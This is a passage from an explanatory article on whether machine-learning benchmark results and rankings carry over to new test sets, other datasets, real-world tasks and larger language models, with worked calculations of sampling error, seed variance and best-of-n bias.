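| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
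| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: AlexNet-style | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new test images, but their ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, these gains would have been less than one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test images was an unlikely cause of the drops, and that CIFAR-10 models had not overfitted more than ImageNet models. They think the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, ImageNet models scored almost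 exactly as they had on the original test.

The CIFAR-10 result looks less reassuring when measured by error rates, but a uniformly harder test would produce the same pattern. The best model's error rate rose 2.8-fold, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the AlexNet-style network's only doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. If a model's margin of success follows a bell curve across images, and every new image is harder by 0.45 standard deviations, an error rate of 1.6% becomes about 4.5% and one of 11.5% becomes about 23%.

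The new images have the same classes and source as the old ones, so the experiment shows that CIFAR-10 rankings hold for other CIFAR-like pictures, but not that they hold for ImageNet. It also can't confirm small differences between models, because the margin of error with 2,000 images is about 1 point. On the original test, neighboring models differ by about 0.4 points on average, with 12.8 points between 1st and 31st place.

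### ImageNet rankings on twelve other datasets

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet and 12 other datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other 12.

| Use of the network | Rank correlation |
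|---|---|
| ImageNet features frozen, new last layer | 0.99 |
| The same, with publicly released networks | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning after ImageNet training | 0.97 |
| Training from scratch | 0.59 |

The high figures are weak evidence that a good design for one dataset is also good for another. Those networks had already trained on ImageNet, and one that had learned more from it had an advantage on every dataset. Only training from scratch tests the design by itself. When the networks were trained that way, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.29 for the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images and 0.86 for the five larger ones, which include both CIFAR datasets.

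That 0.86 seems to contradict the 500-architecture study, where ranks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were almost unrelated. The results may differ because Kornblith and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR pictures to the size each network expected, tuned the training for each network and dataset, and used designs that experts had already refined, whereas the other study generated its designs at random. An average over five datasets is also steadier than a result on one.

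The 0.48 in the table comes from how the networks were trained. The makers of the public networks used different regularization. Four of their regularization choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point, but together they worsened the frozen features by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks.

Kornblith and colleagues averaged log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is accuracy, because a gain of one percentage point means more near 100%. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% doubles them. By this measure, a model that leads by 2 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can have a smaller advantage on ImageNet. A lead of 95% to 93% on CIFAR-10 multiplies the odds by 1.43, and a lead of 78% to 76% on ImageNet multiplies them by only 1.12.

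Averages can also hide differences between datasets. In *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All*, Girish, Dey and colleagues (2022) trained 116 variants of two network families on ImageNet without using its labels, then tested their frozen features on 11 datasets. Among the 69 ResNet variants, the rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.80 for CIFAR-100 and 0.35 for flowers, but −0.24 for aircraft and −0.29 for cars. About 90 of CIFAR-100's classes match or contain an ImageNet class, whereas ImageNet has only ten classes of car and four of aircraft. But overlap in subject matter doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Among the 47 variants of MobileNet, a family of networks for phones, the correlation with CIFAR-100 was only 0.23.

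### Agreement falls among the best networks

*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained every network in two large families on three datasets. One family has 15,625 ways of connecting a network's operations, and the other has 32,768 combinations of layer widths. Rankings of the connection patterns were fairly consistent across the datasets, but rankings of the layer widths were not. Agreement between datasets was dramatically lower among the best networks.

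Some of this drop is inevitable. Suppose each network's accuracy is a general quality that it shows on every dataset, plus a part specific to one dataset. The correlation between two datasets is then

correlation = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of the specific part).

If network quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the dataset-specific part of each score has one of 1 point, the correlation between scores on two datasets is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among good networks whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The correlation is lower because these networks differ less in quality, not because the datasets are more misleading.

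NATS-Bench is also a weak test of what happens at ImageNet's scale. Its third dataset has 120 ImageNet classes, but the images are only 16×16 pixels, smaller than CIFAR-10's. That dataset's test set has 3,000 images, so sampling error alone can give measured accuracy a standard error of up to 0.9 percentage points.

### Sampling error in the test set

If a model labels a share p of all possible images correctly, its accuracy on N random test images has a standard error of

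√(p(1 − p)/N).

On a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 0.05 points at 99.7%, a typical score for a good MNIST model, and 0.22 points at 95%. The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times larger if their errors are independent. A gain must therefore exceed about 0.15 points at 99.7% accuracy, or 0.6 points at 95%, to fall outside the usual 95% margin of error. The three best networks that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 scored between 99.37% and 99.50%, so by this standard the differences between them could be due to chance. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images reduce the standard error, but at 80% accuracy it is still 0.18 points, only slightly less than at 95% on CIFAR-10.

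This calculation is too pessimistic when two models are tested on the same images, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired test uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so b and c should rarely differ by more than about 2√(b + c).

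Suppose A scores 95.3% and B scores 95.0%, a lead of 30 images out of 10,000. If only A is right on b = 100 images and only B is right on c = 70, chance alone would rarely produce a lead above about 26, so A's lead is probably real. If b = 315 and c = 285, that limit rises to about 49, and a lead of 30 could easily be luck. A results table that gives only accuracies would look the same in both cases. Authors can solve this with little effort by publishing each model's predictions.

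### Random seeds and the best of many attempts

Kornblith and colleagues used this paired test (the exact McNemar test) but warn that it compares two trained networks, not two designs. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from and the random order in which it presents the images. The same design trained with another seed produces a different network, so a real lead between one pair of networks can disappear when someone trains the two designs again.

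Dong and colleagues ranked the best 20% of their connection patterns twice, once by average accuracy over several runs and once by accuracy in a single randomly chosen run. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on the small ImageNet pictures. This correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so at 0.70, about 15% of pairs were in the opposite order in the single-run ranking. Two rankings of good networks can therefore disagree noticeably even when the dataset and training recipe are the same.

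Reporting only the best of several runs makes the problem worse. If a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points from run to run, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 0.3 points and the best of 50 by about 0.45. For active learning on CIFAR, Munjal and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1 to 2.5 points, at which the best of ten runs would beat the average by 1.5 to 4 points. A researcher who compares the best run of a new method with an average run of the baseline could therefore report a substantial gain even if the new method is no better.

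The same thing happens when someone tries many ideas. Testing 20 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" improvement if the tests are independent. Small datasets make this easier to do because 20 attempts take little compute. For the same reason, they make the remedy practical, which is to rerun the winner and the baseline with equal numbers of new seeds. Recht and colleagues' result doesn't rule out such false gains, because their new CIFAR-10 test couldn't detect a difference of a few tenths of a point.

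### Small doesn't have to mean easy

Chance matters most when a test barely separates the methods, as with MNIST, where almost every method scores well. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) showed that a small dataset can separate them better. Its dataset, MNIST-1D, has 4,000 training examples, each a curve of only 40 points. A short program generates them by shifting, stretching and tilting ten hand-made shapes that resemble the digits, and adding noise. The table gives accuracy in percent. A linear model can only add up weighted inputs, while a fully connected network has several layers, but nothing in its design reflects which inputs are neighbors.

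| Dataset | Linear | Fully connected | Convolutional | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94 | over 99 | over 99 | – |
| MNIST-1D | 32 | 68 | 94 | 96 |
| MNIST-1D, points shuffled | 32 | 68 | 56 | about 30 |

On MNIST, the accuracies of the fully connected and convolutional networks are within one percentage point of each other. On the much smaller dataset they are 26 percentage points apart, far more than sampling error could produce with 1,000 test examples. The convolutional network does better there because it uses local patterns. Applying the same random shuffle to the points of every example destroys those patterns, and the network's accuracy falls to 56%, below that of the fully connected network (third row).

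Even when a dataset separates methods well, the method that does best on it may not do best on others. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, which sets how strongly each unit responds to its input. The learned function clearly beat the standard ones on MNIST-1D but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Another of his experiments compared ways of pooling, in which a network merges neighboring values. Pooling helped when there were few training examples but not when there were many. Grosse doubts that the best method on one dataset will also be best on another, but he expects tradeoffs like this one to hold on new data. A researcher who knows that pooling matters most when data is scarce can use that on a new problem, regardless of which method won on the old one.

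### ImageNet and practical tasks

ImageNet is itself a benchmark, and doing better on it is only useful if performance also improves on the images people need to classify. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes. The table covers the networks with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The last column uses a straight-line fit to show how many points of performance on each dataset came with each extra point on ImageNet.

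| Task | Training images | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 14,071 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in human cells | 22,582 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 46,372 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | 21,600 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

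On four of the six datasets, a ten-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less. The trends looked much stronger when the team included older networks such as AlexNet, so here too agreement was weaker among the best models. Kornblith and colleagues had found consistent gains on their 12 datasets, but Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 came from the web, as ImageNet did.

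A flat trend can also mean that a task has no room for improvement. A mediocre ImageNet model already scores 99% on MNIST, so better ones can't gain much there. Fang and colleagues therefore compared their networks with the winners of public competitions. On the eye disease task, the winning team reached 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. With larger pictures, more augmentation and extra data, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. The task had room for improvement, and more augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03, but a better ImageNet network didn't help.

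All six datasets have fewer training images than CIFAR-10, and none has more than 28 classes, so in both respects they are closer to the small benchmarks than to ImageNet. Failing on ImageNet is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a method for every practical use. CIFAR-10 may still be a poor guide to these datasets, because its tiny pictures of frogs and trucks have little in common with retinal scans.

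### Predicting large language models from small runs

Developers of large language models face the same problem because they can't afford to train a full-sized model for every option, so they train small models first and extrapolate. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controlled experiment on small models can show that a change causes an improvement in those models, but no number of small runs can show whether it does the same in large ones. Checking that requires training some large models.

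Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did this for the choice of training text. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 1,050 models. They then compared the collections in pairs and counted how often the one that produced better small models also produced better models at the largest size, judged by average accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions.

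Ranking the collections with 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Training such a model takes about 2% as much compute as training the largest, because it has about a seventh as many parameters and uses about a seventh as much text. But 25 collections make 300 pairs, so about 60 were still in the wrong order.

Extrapolating from several sizes should do better in principle, because it can detect that one collection is improving faster than another. A typical method first fits the model's loss (its error in predicting text) to the amount of computation C, and then converts the loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

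L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none led to better decisions than using runs at a single small size with the same amount of computation. The trends often crossed, but the team found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. Even among the largest models, the standard deviation across random seeds reached 2 points for some collections.

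Changing the measure helped more than adding model sizes. If a small model gets nearly every programming problem wrong, its accuracy can't be used to judge its training text, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer can still rise. On two programming tests, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct decisions from close to guessing to about 80%. It did not help on two mathematics tests.

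### Small runs with the wrong settings

Small training runs sometimes mislead because of their settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one text collection, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed which version produced the better model. Using the same settings for every collection favors the collections those settings happen to suit, and developers will retune the settings for the full-sized model anyway.

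A single training step shows the reason. With learning rate η, the loss changes by roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well the step points toward lower loss and b reflects how sharply the loss curves. Suppose one collection has a = 1 and b = 10, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 5. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss more, by 0.0090 against 0.0085. At η = 0.05, the second lowers it more, by 0.0325 against 0.025.

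Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small model at a tiny learning rate, where the first term dominates. The resulting model is poor, but its only purpose is to rank the collections. Across 23 collections, its ranking had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. At the standard learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly.

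### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Several newer optimizers were claimed to reach the same loss up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately at several model sizes. It defined speedup as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

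Weak baselines explained much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, which matched the speedup claimed for many of them. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. For the best group of optimizers, which includes Muon, the speedup also shrank as models grew, from about 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. Extrapolating a curve fitted to the results suggests that Muon will fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is a long way from the models tested, which were at most a sixth of that size.

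In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the decline is inevitable. They derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's learning rate and other settings as a model gets larger. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers kept a speedup of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the speedup quickly disappeared.

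Small tuning errors can also change a measured speedup substantially. Loss falls so slowly with computation, roughly as C^(−0.05), that a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in computation. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Slightly poor settings for Muon could therefore account for part of the decline. The two studies also trained on different amounts of text relative to model size, so Qiu and colleagues haven't shown that tuning explains the whole decline.

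Which optimizer is better also depends on whether developers fine-tune the model afterwards. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with either Muon or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Muon gave the better combination of learning the new task and retaining the original text when the original training had been short, but AdamW did better when the models had been trained on more text.

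On a mathematics dataset, this happened at 320 tokens (word fragments) per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest. The total number of tokens at the crossing point changed much less, from about 9.6 billion to 6 billion. Li and colleagues found the same reversal when they chose the original training settings for the best results after fine-tuning, so it doesn't come only from choosing settings by the wrong measure.
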